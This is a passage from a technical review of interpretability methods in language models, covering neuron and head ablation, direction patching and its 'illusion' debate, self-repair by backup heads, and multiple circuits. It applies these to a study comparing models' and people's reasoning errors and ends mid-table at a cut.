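Bertolazzi and colleagues' results suggest why removing neurons may not separate content from structure. In an invented example with four coordinates, the pattern for validity is $(1, 1, 1, -1)$ and the pattern for plausibility is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, so their cosine is 0.5. Every coordinate has the same magnitude in both patterns, so zeroing any set of coordinates removes the same share of each and cannot delete plausibility while keeping validity.

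It is still possible to remove the plausibility direction itself. If $\hat{p}$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the operation is

$$x \leftarrow x - (x \cdot \hat{p})\,\hat{p}$$

In the example, this removes the plausibility pattern completely and turns the validity pattern into $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, -1.5)$, which still has 87% of its original length. At a cosine of 0.6, about the level in the real models, 80% would remain. So when neurons serve several functions, two concepts can be impossible to separate by removing units but still mostly separable by removing a direction.

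Ablating attention heads could still separate logic from belief, even though Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the directions for validity and plausibility overlap. They measured the residual stream, not the outputs of single heads. One head could write only information about validity and another only information about plausibility, and their outputs could still overlap in the stream. Ablating the second head would then remove the influence of belief and leave the logic intact. The overlap is therefore compatible with Studdiford and Lupyan's separation of content-sensitive heads from structure-sensitive ones, as long as individual heads don't write both kinds of information.

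Ablating a head shows whether the model's answer depended on that head's normal output. Steering can't show this, because it adds a signal that may not otherwise have been present. But steering can show that a pattern spread over thousands of coordinates is enough to change an answer, even when no single coordinate has a noticeable effect. Ablating units one at a time could easily miss such a pattern.

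Removing a direction takes away a signal that is already present, and the signal doesn't have to be concentrated in a few units. Bertolazzi and colleagues instead add the same corrective vector to the activations for every argument, which leaves the differences between plausible and implausible arguments unchanged at that layer. A more direct test would remove the plausibility direction while the model judges validity. If belief acts through that direction, the content effect should shrink, and accuracy should rise on arguments where logic and belief conflict. Removing random directions that carry as much of the variation in the activations should do neither.

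## Is a single neuron the right thing to label?

A neuron can be invariant to one kind of change and very sensitive to another. For example, a neuron that fires equally for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" is invariant to word order, but it might be firing only because of the word "Mary", which would make it very sensitive to content.

### Changing the script or the word order

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of invariance in MLP neurons. They searched for neurons that fire much more often in some languages than in others, then repeated the search on two altered versions of the text. They wrote languages such as Hindi and Russian in Latin script for one version, and shuffled the words within each sentence for the other.

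Neurons that both searches selected count as invariant to the change. This invariance is loose because a neuron only has to remain selective for the language, and its activation on a particular sentence can still change.

Changing the script altered which neurons were selected much more than changing the word order did. In Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the neurons selected before and after (shared neurons divided by all selected neurons) was about 0.25 for script and about 0.6 for word order. The model translated Russian nearly as well from Latin script as from Cyrillic, so a failure to understand the altered text can't be the whole explanation.

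Shuffling preserves the words and their spelling but destroys most of the grammar. Order-invariant neurons therefore respond to content, meaning which words or characters are present, rather than to structure. Verma and colleagues zeroed these neurons in all layers at once and, separately, those that the search had selected only for unshuffled text. The table gives perplexity on ordinary text as a multiple of the intact model's.

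| | Llama 3.2 1B, order-invariant | Llama 3.2 1B, order-sensitive | Llama 3 8B, order-invariant | Llama 3 8B, order-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.12 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Hindi | 2.79 | 1.08 | 4.35 | 0.86 |
| French | 1.12 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Chinese | 1.22 | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.93 |

Removing the order-invariant neurons did more harm in every row, and the same was true in Gemma 2 2B. Removing random sets changed perplexity by less than 6% in the two Llama models. The Llama models' mistakes also fit the idea that the order-invariant neurons carry content. Without these neurons, the Llama models put Latin letters inside Hindi words, while Gemma's output stayed fluent.

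The size of the difference is less certain. At an overlap of 0.6, the order-invariant set is about three times as large as the order-sensitive one, so we'd expect removing it to do more harm. The perplexities are also strange. The English figures for Llama 3.2 1B imply that the intact model had a perplexity of roughly 2,300, whereas Qin and colleagues measured 17.9 for the same model on other text. In Gemma, zeroing random neurons multiplied perplexity by anywhere from 0.15 to 3.15. We would therefore give some weight to the large effects on Hindi in the Llama models, but very little to the ratios close to 1.

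For the script test, Verma and colleagues instead replaced neurons' activations with their averages in another language. Giving script-invariant neurons their English averages raised perplexity on Hindi by only 5% to 6% in the Llama models. Doing the same to the neurons selected only for Hindi in its own script multiplied perplexity by 7.74 in the larger model and by 0.31 in the smaller one. Verma and colleagues attribute the smaller model's drop to it switching to English. That makes sense if they measured perplexity on the model's own output, but switching to English should raise perplexity on a fixed Hindi text.

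These results don't show whether script-invariance or order-invariance matters more, because zeroing neurons can have very different effects from replacing their activations with another language's average. The paper's main text concludes that neurons matter more if they are invariant to surface changes. But its appendix concludes that neurons tied to script are important for generating text and that neurons unaffected by script aren't. The appendix's conclusion fits the results from the Llama models better.

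### A word or its meaning

A neuron that responds to "bank" might represent a financial institution, or just the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to separate these possibilities with 407 ambiguous words and nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. They compared MLP activations for pairs of sentences that shared a word, a meaning, both or neither. If $M$ is the average similarity of the activations, the relative contribution of the word itself is

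$$R = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

A positive value means that sharing a word makes activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. In GPT-2, the value fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. It was positive in every layer of every model.

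To classify individual neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa compared each neuron's average activations on sentences using two senses of a word, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the neuron's standard deviation within a sense. A neuron is sense-selective if the result is above 2, and sense-blind if the result is below 0.5 and the neuron is more active than the median. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons were sense-selective in any layer. Some of these are probably false positives, because the words had as few as five sentences per sense. With only five sentences per sense and normally distributed noise, about 1% of neurons would score above 2 by chance.

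They then replaced neurons' activations at the ambiguous word with their averages over the whole dataset. The main test covered 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons in each group:

| Neurons ablated | Change in perplexity, sense A | Change in perplexity, sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

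Ait Hou and Hwa calculate that ablating sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific to one sense as ablating sense-blind ones. Most of this difference comes from sense B. The evidence for sense A is weak because the rise of 0.55 is smaller than the change from ablating random neurons. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating sense-selective neurons changed the model's predictions three to five times as much as ablating the other groups, but in models of 12 to 13 billion it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

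The sense-blind neurons had little effect on either sense, perhaps because many other neurons also carry the word's identity. A probe could identify the word about 85% of the time from any group, including the random one.

Changing *painting* to *mountain* in Studdiford and Lupyan's compass problem changes both the word and the kind of object, so a head that responds to the change might be responding to the word alone. Replacing *painting* with *picture* would help distinguish a response to the word from a response to the kind of object. A head that encodes that the object belongs indoors should hardly respond to *picture*, but a head that tracks the word should respond about as much as it does to *mountain*.

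### Neurons that serve several features

Many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps only slightly with the others. A single neuron then helps represent several features.

For example, suppose two neurons represent three features:

- "north" as $(1, 0)$
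- "painting" as $(-0.5, 0.87)$
- "past tense" as $(-0.5, -0.87)$

Later layers measure each feature by multiplying the activations by its direction and adding up the results. With only "painting" present, the result is $0.5^2 + 0.87^2 \approx 1$. A researcher who looks for what activates the first neuron most would label it "north". Zeroing that neuron removes "north" completely, but it also lowers the measurement for "painting" to 0.75, and "past tense" loses the same amount. In a real model, removing a few hundred neurons might slightly weaken thousands of features unrelated to those neurons' labels. This would look like the general damage that makes ablations of content-sensitive units hard to interpret.

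Ait Hou and Hwa argue that researchers overestimate superposition, because a neuron that fires for both senses of "bank" may just represent the word. Among pairs of inputs that activated neurons with apparently unrelated meanings, about 57% shared a word. But that figure applies only to ambiguous words, and their correction reclassified just 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons in GPT-2 that a standard measure had flagged, so most of the apparent overlap between features still needs another explanation.

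### Selective neurons that networks can do without

Researchers were already questioning the importance of selective neurons in image networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{others}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{others}}}$$

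Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{others}}$ is its average activation for all the other classes. They then zeroed units one at a time and measured how much this harmed the network. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers.

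How much a single unit seems to matter depends on the performance measure. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirms that removing one unit hardly changes average accuracy, but also reports large losses on particular classes. For example, removing a unit selective for beds badly damaged recognition of bedrooms and similar scenes. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) reports that the class that suffers isn't always the one the unit prefers, and that gains on other classes can hide the loss.

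Removing units one at a time can also miss functions that several units share. According to the review *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), one study found that selective units were no more important than others when removed individually, but mildly beneficial when many were removed together. The results for image networks therefore show that a neuron's preferences are a poor guide to what will happen when it is removed, not that selective units are useless.

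### Patching a direction

If features correspond to directions, it makes sense to intervene on a direction instead of a neuron. To patch from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ along a direction $v$ of length 1, a researcher changes only the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

$$a_B \leftarrow a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\, v$$

The direction often comes from *distributed alignment search*, which trains $v$ so that patching along it produces the desired answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction can produce that answer even if the model doesn't normally use the direction.

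Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units with activations $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit tracks the input, but nothing reads it. The second could change the output, but it is always zero. Only the third does any work. Here is what happens when a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

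| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch is as effective as patching the third unit. The two inputs produce different values of $h_1$, and the patch transfers half of that difference to $h_2$, which changes the output. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ *disconnected*, $h_2$ *dormant*, and the result an interpretability illusion.

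They found something similar in GPT-2 small when it had to work out which of two people receives something. If Mary and John go shopping and John then hands over some milk, the model names Mary as the recipient, partly by using information about which name came first. They patched in this information from sentences with the names in the opposite order and measured how far the model's preference for the correct name fell, where a 100% fall means that the two names became equally likely on average. Patching a whole MLP layer increased the preference by 8%, while patching only one learned direction within that layer reduced it by 46.7%.

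Much of that direction can't affect anything by itself. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5% when they removed the part that the relevant later heads couldn't read.

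### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a good representation will usually have some part that later layers ignore, so the test of removing that part can rule out directions the model uses.

Their example is $h_3$ in the copying network. The part of $h_3$ that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with that vector produces only 20% of the original effect, but the full effect returns if the vector is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires. Rescaling therefore removes the loss, although a footnote in the reply says it would make the loss larger. The same happens for the misleading combination of $h_1$ and $h_2$, because only one direction in this network affects the output. So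 the test can't distinguish good directions from misleading ones in the toy network, but this doesn't explain the large drop in GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The learned MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues, who had anticipated this objection, have the stronger argument here. They argue that several components contribute to the answer, so one that consistently shifts the logit difference by almost half is important even if it rarely reverses the answer alone.

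Wu and colleagues make a stronger argument about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed a model's answers about facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so a direction may only produce one particular answer, and there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts.

The remaining disagreement is about what counts as part of a model's mechanism. In the copying network, patching along $h_1$ minus $h_2$ lowers the output by 4, and patching along $h_1$ plus $h_2$ raises it by 4. One can therefore say that the network has two extra pathways that normally cancel. Wu and colleagues regard such pathways as real. Makelov and colleagues accept that cancelling pathways could exist, but their argument implies that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain some, which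 they find implausible.

The reply also gives a reason not to label single attention heads. Wu and colleagues looked for the information about name order in the same layer of GPT-2. Patching a learned direction in any one head never changed the answer, but patching one across the output of the whole attention block did so in about 48% of cases. The two heads that contributed most changed the answer in less than 20% of cases, even when patched together. No single head carried enough of the information to change the answer, though each may still have shifted the logit difference a little.

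### The training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why a learned direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations and $w$ the sensitivity of the answer to each coordinate. For small changes, the effect of patching along $d$ is $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. If the directions $d_1, \ldots, d_n$ are perpendicular and together span the whole space, their effects add up to the effect of patching everything:

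$$w \cdot \Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w \cdot d_i)(d_i \cdot \Delta)$$

One direction can therefore contribute more than the total only if the others' combined contribution is negative. By this approximation, the learned direction in GPT-2's MLP layer contributed 46.7% and the rest of the layer contributed about −55%, for a total of −8%.

Distributed alignment search usually learns a direction by making the desired answer as probable as possible, so it favours directions whose effects the rest of the activation normally cancels. On film reviews, patching one learned direction just before the output of a small Qwen2.5 model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, to reward matching the effect of replacing the input instead of exceeding it. This removed most of the excess across 14 models.

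These results partly support both positions. Directions trained in the usual way had significant effects even at places in the network where patching the whole activation had none, as Makelov and colleagues feared. But most of this excess effect comes from how researchers train the directions, as Wu and colleagues suspected. As of 2026, there is good evidence that a larger effect doesn't make a learned direction a better explanation.

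Comparing a direction with the whole activation won't catch every misleading direction. In the copying network, patching the combination of $h_1$ and $h_2$ has exactly the same effect as patching all three units, so the comparison shows no excess effect. Seeing that the patch works in an unusual way requires knowing the network's normal activity, such as that $h_2$ is always zero.

A researcher could find a direction for the noun in the compass problem without training on the answer, by subtracting the average activation on mountain prompts from the average on painting prompts, much as Bertolazzi and colleagues did for validity and plausibility. This method doesn't select the direction for having a large effect. The researcher could then patch along the direction in prompts not used in the averages, and compare the result with patching the whole residual stream at the same position. If patching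 the direction changed the answer more than patching the whole stream did, the rest of the stream would normally cancel some of the direction's effect, and attributing all of that effect to the noun would be a mistake.

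## Could a different set of units have produced the same result?

Showing that a group of units affects an answer doesn't show that the model needs that particular group. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay by Cammarata for the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for the working hypothesis that most neurons in current language models have one main job. In one demonstration, Qwen3-32B correctly answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the villain, but says "Simba", the hero, when 18 neurons are removed. According to Yavuz, the probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without those neurons and 0.91 without 18 random neurons from the same layers.

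The riddle takes two steps, and "Simba" is the answer to the first. A model may give that answer whenever something disrupts the second step, so it may not show that the 18 neurons help the model take that step. Smaller models often stop at the first step without any intervention. For example, when Yavuz asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set, a typical mistake was "Denmark".

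The demonstration also doesn't show whether fewer neurons would have been enough, whether other neurons could have had the same effect, or whether these 18 matter for any other question. Goodfire's write-up doesn't explain why the group has 18 neurons or what replaced their activations.

### Every subset of 12 neurons

Yavuz studied these issues in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using new groups of neurons rather than Goodfire's. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", and for each model kept the 10 or 11 it could answer reliably.

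For each question, Yavuz also asked the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Yavuz then selected the 12 neurons whose activations, when copied from the one-step question into the two-step question, most reduced the lead of "Scar" over "Simba". The answer flips if "Simba" overtakes "Scar". Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could measure every subset.

| | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
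|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer: median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median drop in the answer's lead, same question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
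| Median drop when the same 12 neurons are patched on other questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |

A drop of more than 100% means the wrong answer is now ahead. Most of the groups contained more neurons than necessary, and their effects were largely limited to one question. Yavuz's capital-city neurons, by contrast, had nearly the same effect on new questions as on the original ones.

Only part of the effect is specific to Simba, though. When Yavuz instead copied in activations from an unrelated two-step question, the lead still fell by 85% to 92%. So about half of the original effect may come from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying the wrong one.

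The subsets with no neuron in common need careful interpretation, because they don't have to be separate mechanisms. Suppose four neurons each reduce the lead by 1.1, and their effects add up. If the lead is 2, any two of them flip the answer, so the group contains two separate pairs that each suffice. If the lead is 4, it takes all four. The neurons do exactly the same thing in both cases, and only the model's initial confidence differs. In general, if effects add up and none is negative, two subsets $A$ and $B$ with no neuron in common can each overcome a lead of $m_0$ only if the whole group could overcome twice that lead:

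$$\Delta(A) > m_0 \ \text{ and } \ \Delta(B) > m_0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta(A \cup B) > 2m_0$$

Here $\Delta$ is the drop in the lead. Effects roughly added up in Yavuz's groups, although the effect of a subset was typically about 20% smaller than the sum of its parts' effects. As predicted, separate sufficient subsets were more common when the lead was small. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a lead below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz describes this link between confidence and separate subsets as exploratory, because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after looking at the Qwen results.

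These counts cover only subsets of the 12 selected neurons, so there could be many more alternatives elsewhere in each model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Yavuz may have needed fewer because the patches typically both lowered the logit of the right answer, by 3.7, and raised that of the wrong one, by 4.1.

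### Backups that hide an important unit

Some alternatives become active only after an ablation. In 2022, researchers found this in GPT-2 small with the problem about Mary and John. Three heads copy the recipient's name, "Mary", to the output. Another eight contribute much less, but become more active when researchers ablate the first three. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described the same kind of compensation after ablating other heads and whole layers. They called it the Hydra effect, but the more general name is self-repair.

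Self-repair can make an important unit look unimportant. In an invented example, head P adds 2 to the logit difference and head C adds 0.5. Head B is a backup that adds nothing while P is active and 1.8 when P is ablated. Ablating P therefore lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, less than the 0.5 lost by ablating C.

| Heads ablated | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | |
| P | 2.3 | 0.2 |
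| B | 2.5 | 0 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| P and C | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| P and B | 0.5 | 2.0 |

A researcher who ablated one head at a time would think B was useless and would rank C first, even though P supplies 80% of the intact model's preference. The researcher would have to ablate P and B together to see how much the answer depends on what they do.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a real model, GPT-2 small. Ablating the three main heads reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating all 11 heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

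Part of self-repair happens because a transformer rescales the residual stream before each step, so removing a large contribution makes the others count for more. When Gong and colleagues held this rescaling fixed, the backups' importance still grew about 80% as much, so rescaling explains only a small part of the compensation in this circuit.

Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless unit if researchers examine each unit only in the intact model. Its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it can all be the same. Their method therefore ablates each candidate unit $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set $S$, and calculates how much its effect grows:

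$$\text{growth}(u) = D(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - D(u \mid S \text{ present})$$

$D$ is the size of the change in the model's predictions across the whole vocabulary, so the method doesn't require a correct answer. If we use the logit difference instead, B in the example has a growth of 1.8, because ablating B has no effect on the logit difference while P is present but lowers it by 1.8 once P is removed. C has a growth of zero, because ablating it has the same effect in both cases.

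The method ranked a known backup head above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues first removed a different set of three heads, whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, no better than chance. The method therefore detects heads that compensate for a particular loss, rather than heads that react to any damage.

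They also tested whether the selected heads carry out the repair. After ablating the main three, they held the top eight candidates at their outputs from the intact model, which prevented them from compensating. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Doing the same to eight random heads reduced it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. In 11 of 12 tests on four mechanisms, heads with more growth tended to carry more of the repair, but the average correlation across all 12 was only about 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues used the method to add missing heads to circuits that continue repeated text. Adding these heads worked better than adding random heads in all eight models, but better than adding the next most obvious heads of the same type in only five.

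### Could backups hide the role of structure-sensitive heads?

Self-repair could explain why removing structure-sensitive heads affected the fit to human responses less than removing content-sensitive ones did, but Studdiford and Lupyan didn't test this. Their sorting method would be especially likely to miss backups, because it scores heads by what they write in the intact model. They would remove a head like P because it would get a high abstraction score. A head like B would score close to zero for both content and structure, so it would rank in the middle, stay in the model and take over P's function.

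There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Heads' estimated contributions correlate strongly with the effects of actually ablating them, which wouldn't happen if self-repair hid some important heads and not others. But the correlation would still be strong if self-repair restored a similar share of every head's contribution, say 70%. For the explanation to hold, self-repair would also have to compensate more for structure-sensitive heads than for content-sensitive ones. The opposite seems at least as likely, since content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, which leaves more of the model to compensate for their loss. Structure-sensitive heads may also simply matter more for accuracy than for resemblance to people.

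Joint ablation could help test whether self-repair explains the original result. A researcher would remove a small group of structure-sensitive heads, rank the remaining heads by growth, and then remove the top-ranked ones too. As a control, they would remove the same structure-sensitive heads plus random heads equal in number to the top-ranked ones. They would then repeat both steps for content-sensitive heads. Self-repair would be a good explanation if removing the likely backups, rather than random heads, caused a much larger extra loss of fit for the structure-sensitive group than for the content-sensitive group, and the ablations did similar general damage.

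### Many explanations of one network

Even complete access to a network doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that the researchers could list and test the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that calculates XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

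XOR is useful here because a network can calculate it in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both methods always give the same answer, so only the network's internal activity could show which one it uses.

Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways:

- **Starting with the circuit.** They tested every part of the network by removing the rest. They found 85 circuits that calculated XOR perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 536 interpretations, meaning ways of assigning logical operations to its neurons that were consistent with their activations.
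- **Starting with the algorithm.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as the steps of each algorithm should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

The total of more than 45,000 explanations probably exaggerates the disagreement. A circuit that works will often still work with one harmless connection added, and that version would count as a second circuit. But the two algorithms are different accounts of what the network does, and both passed the same standard test.

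Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to about 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first method. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. Language models learn far more than four tasks but are also far larger, so it is hard to predict from these results how many explanations they have.

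Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, which studies the problem about John and Mary in GPT-2. They searched for a set of connections that could solve it with all the others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. These two sets, called circuits, had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common. Both always preferred the correct name. As they found more circuits, up to 20, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking.

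Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the same task coexist in the intact model, unlike backups, which become active only after a failure. Their results make this less clear. When they removed either circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give, even though over 90% of the other circuit's connections remained. So each circuit can do the task alone, but what remains of it after the other is removed can't do the task within the rest of the model. Both circuits may need the 96 connections they share, or the search may have found combinations of connections that work only when the rest of the model is removed.

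*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) raises the same issue for facts. It reports that several paths through a model can each produce the same fact, but it's unclear whether the model normally uses all of them or whether some are left over from training.

Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter for practical purposes. Someone who wants to stop a model from saying "Scar" needs only one set of neurons that works. Explaining *why* the model says "Scar" requires more than finding a set that works, because two incompatible explanations can't both describe the computation that took place.

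### Testing a claim about location

Researchers who claim that certain units produce a behaviour should report the smallest subset that has the same effect. They can't test every subset of 200 heads, but they can sample subsets of each size and plot the effect against the size. Because the smallest successful subset is selected from many, its success may be partly due to luck. Testing it on new prompts would show whether the effect is real and how far it extends. In Yavuz's study, the ranking of subsets hardly changed when the questions were reworded, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98.

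Researchers should also search for alternative groups of units that don't overlap with the original group, and report the model's initial logit difference, because alternatives are easy to find when it is small. Before concluding that a unit doesn't matter, they should ablate it together with its likely backups.

Studdiford and Lupyan attribute human-like answers to a kind of head, not to a particular list of heads, so some alternatives would not harm their claim. If removing either of two non-overlapping groups of content-sensitive heads lowered the fit to human responses, that would support it. The claim would be threatened if removing a group of content-invariant heads lowered the fit just as much without doing more general damage. The comparison with random heads makes it unlikely that most groups have this effect, but a few could. One could look for them by adapting Chen and colleagues'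 approach, searching outside the content-sensitive group for the heads whose removal most reduces the fit at a given perplexity and then testing those heads on scenarios that the search didn't use.

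## Do these findings show how people reason?

Nobody can switch off parts of a healthy person's brain to see which mistakes disappear, so Studdiford and Lupyan use models to draw a conclusion about people. Their argument has three steps:

1. People and models find the same everyday problems hard.
2. In models, this resemblance depends on content-sensitive heads.
3. So people also solve such problems largely by matching patterns, rather than by applying an abstract model of the situation.

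The evidence for the first step is stronger for broad types of problem than for single nouns. The correlation between human accuracy and Gemma 4 12B's logit differences was 0.89 across types of problem, but only 0.40 across items that differ in one noun. The second step is uncertain because general damage could explain much of the lost fit. The third step also assumes that similar errors have similar causes.

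In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) distinguish mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary. Their case study suggests that some visual reasoning tasks don't require feedback connections, as earlier work had suggested they did, but people might still use feedback for those tasks. Similarly, content-sensitive heads may produce human-like answers in a different way from people.

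Models may also share human errors only because they learn from human writing. If people understand compass directions in the abstract but rarely use them indoors, a model trained on their writing could learn to fail on questions about paintings without having that abstract understanding. Its content-sensitive heads would then explain the model's error but not the human one.

### Competence and performance

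A person who gives a wrong answer may still know the rule. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Most people struggle with "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked" because it strains their working memory, even though they know the grammar.

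To find out whether a subject has knowledge it doesn't show, researchers remove whatever might keep it from showing that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on something. Looking doesn't require the motor control that holding a toy does. Such tests can also confirm that an ability is missing. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to test whether only the vocal tract keeps chimpanzees from using language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

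Firestone mainly worries that people dismiss machines too quickly for making strange mistakes, and *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models. But the distinction also applies to Studdiford and Lupyan's participants, who may have had an abstract rule for north and south and failed to use it when the object was a painting.

Studdiford and Lupyan reply that mere performance errors would be sporadic, whereas the human errors they found are consistent and predictable. They tested a second group and repeated some questions later in the session. Answering a question wrong the first time multiplied the odds of answering it wrong the second time by 3.84. (The paper describes repeating only the questions people got wrong, but this comparison also requires repeating some they got right.) Participants also wrote justifications for their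 answers, including wrong ones.

These results are good evidence against random guessing and momentary inattention as the main explanation, but they don't rule out systematic performance limits. For example, most people struggle with the sentence about Jay's son every time they read it, and a psychologist could predict this from how deeply its clauses are nested, yet it is a standard example of a performance failure. Studdiford and Lupyan also accept that someone who makes the compass mistake can step back and recognize it, which suggests the person has the competence. Their evidence is therefore about how people usually answer such questions, and it leaves open what people are able to do.

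Some of the answers may not be mistakes. When coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79% of participants correctly said that the coffee gets colder, but fewer than 1% said this about stew. A reader might assume that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew and is about to move it there. "Warmer" is then a sensible answer, and the reader could have reached it with an abstract model of stoves and heat, because changing the noun changed what they assumed and not how they reasoned. Studdiford and Lupyan's account of pattern matching includes this kind of unstated context, so it is hard to tell here whether participants were matching patterns or reasoning abstractly from different assumptions. Asking them where they pictured the stew would help.

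### Content-sensitive parts in a content-invariant whole

It is also risky to infer how a system reasons from the kind of parts it has, because content-sensitive parts can jointly produce behaviour that ignores content. Studdiford and Lupyan credit this point to "Enyan and McCoy", meaning Zhang and McCoy (2026). *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, the paper they cite, is about a slightly different question, whether one formula can explain why several interpretability methods work. The formula, which McCoy and colleagues used to replace networks' representations, multiplies each filler's vector by the vector of its role. It does show how the point could be true.

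In an invented example, *painting* is $(2, 1)$, *mountain* is $(1, 2)$, *north* is $(2, 1)$ and *south* is $(1, 2)$. Multiplying each number for the noun by each number for the direction gives four products, one per unit. Later layers add the first and third products and subtract the second and fourth to get the logit difference between "North of" and "South of".

| | Painting to the north | Mountain to the north | Painting to the south |
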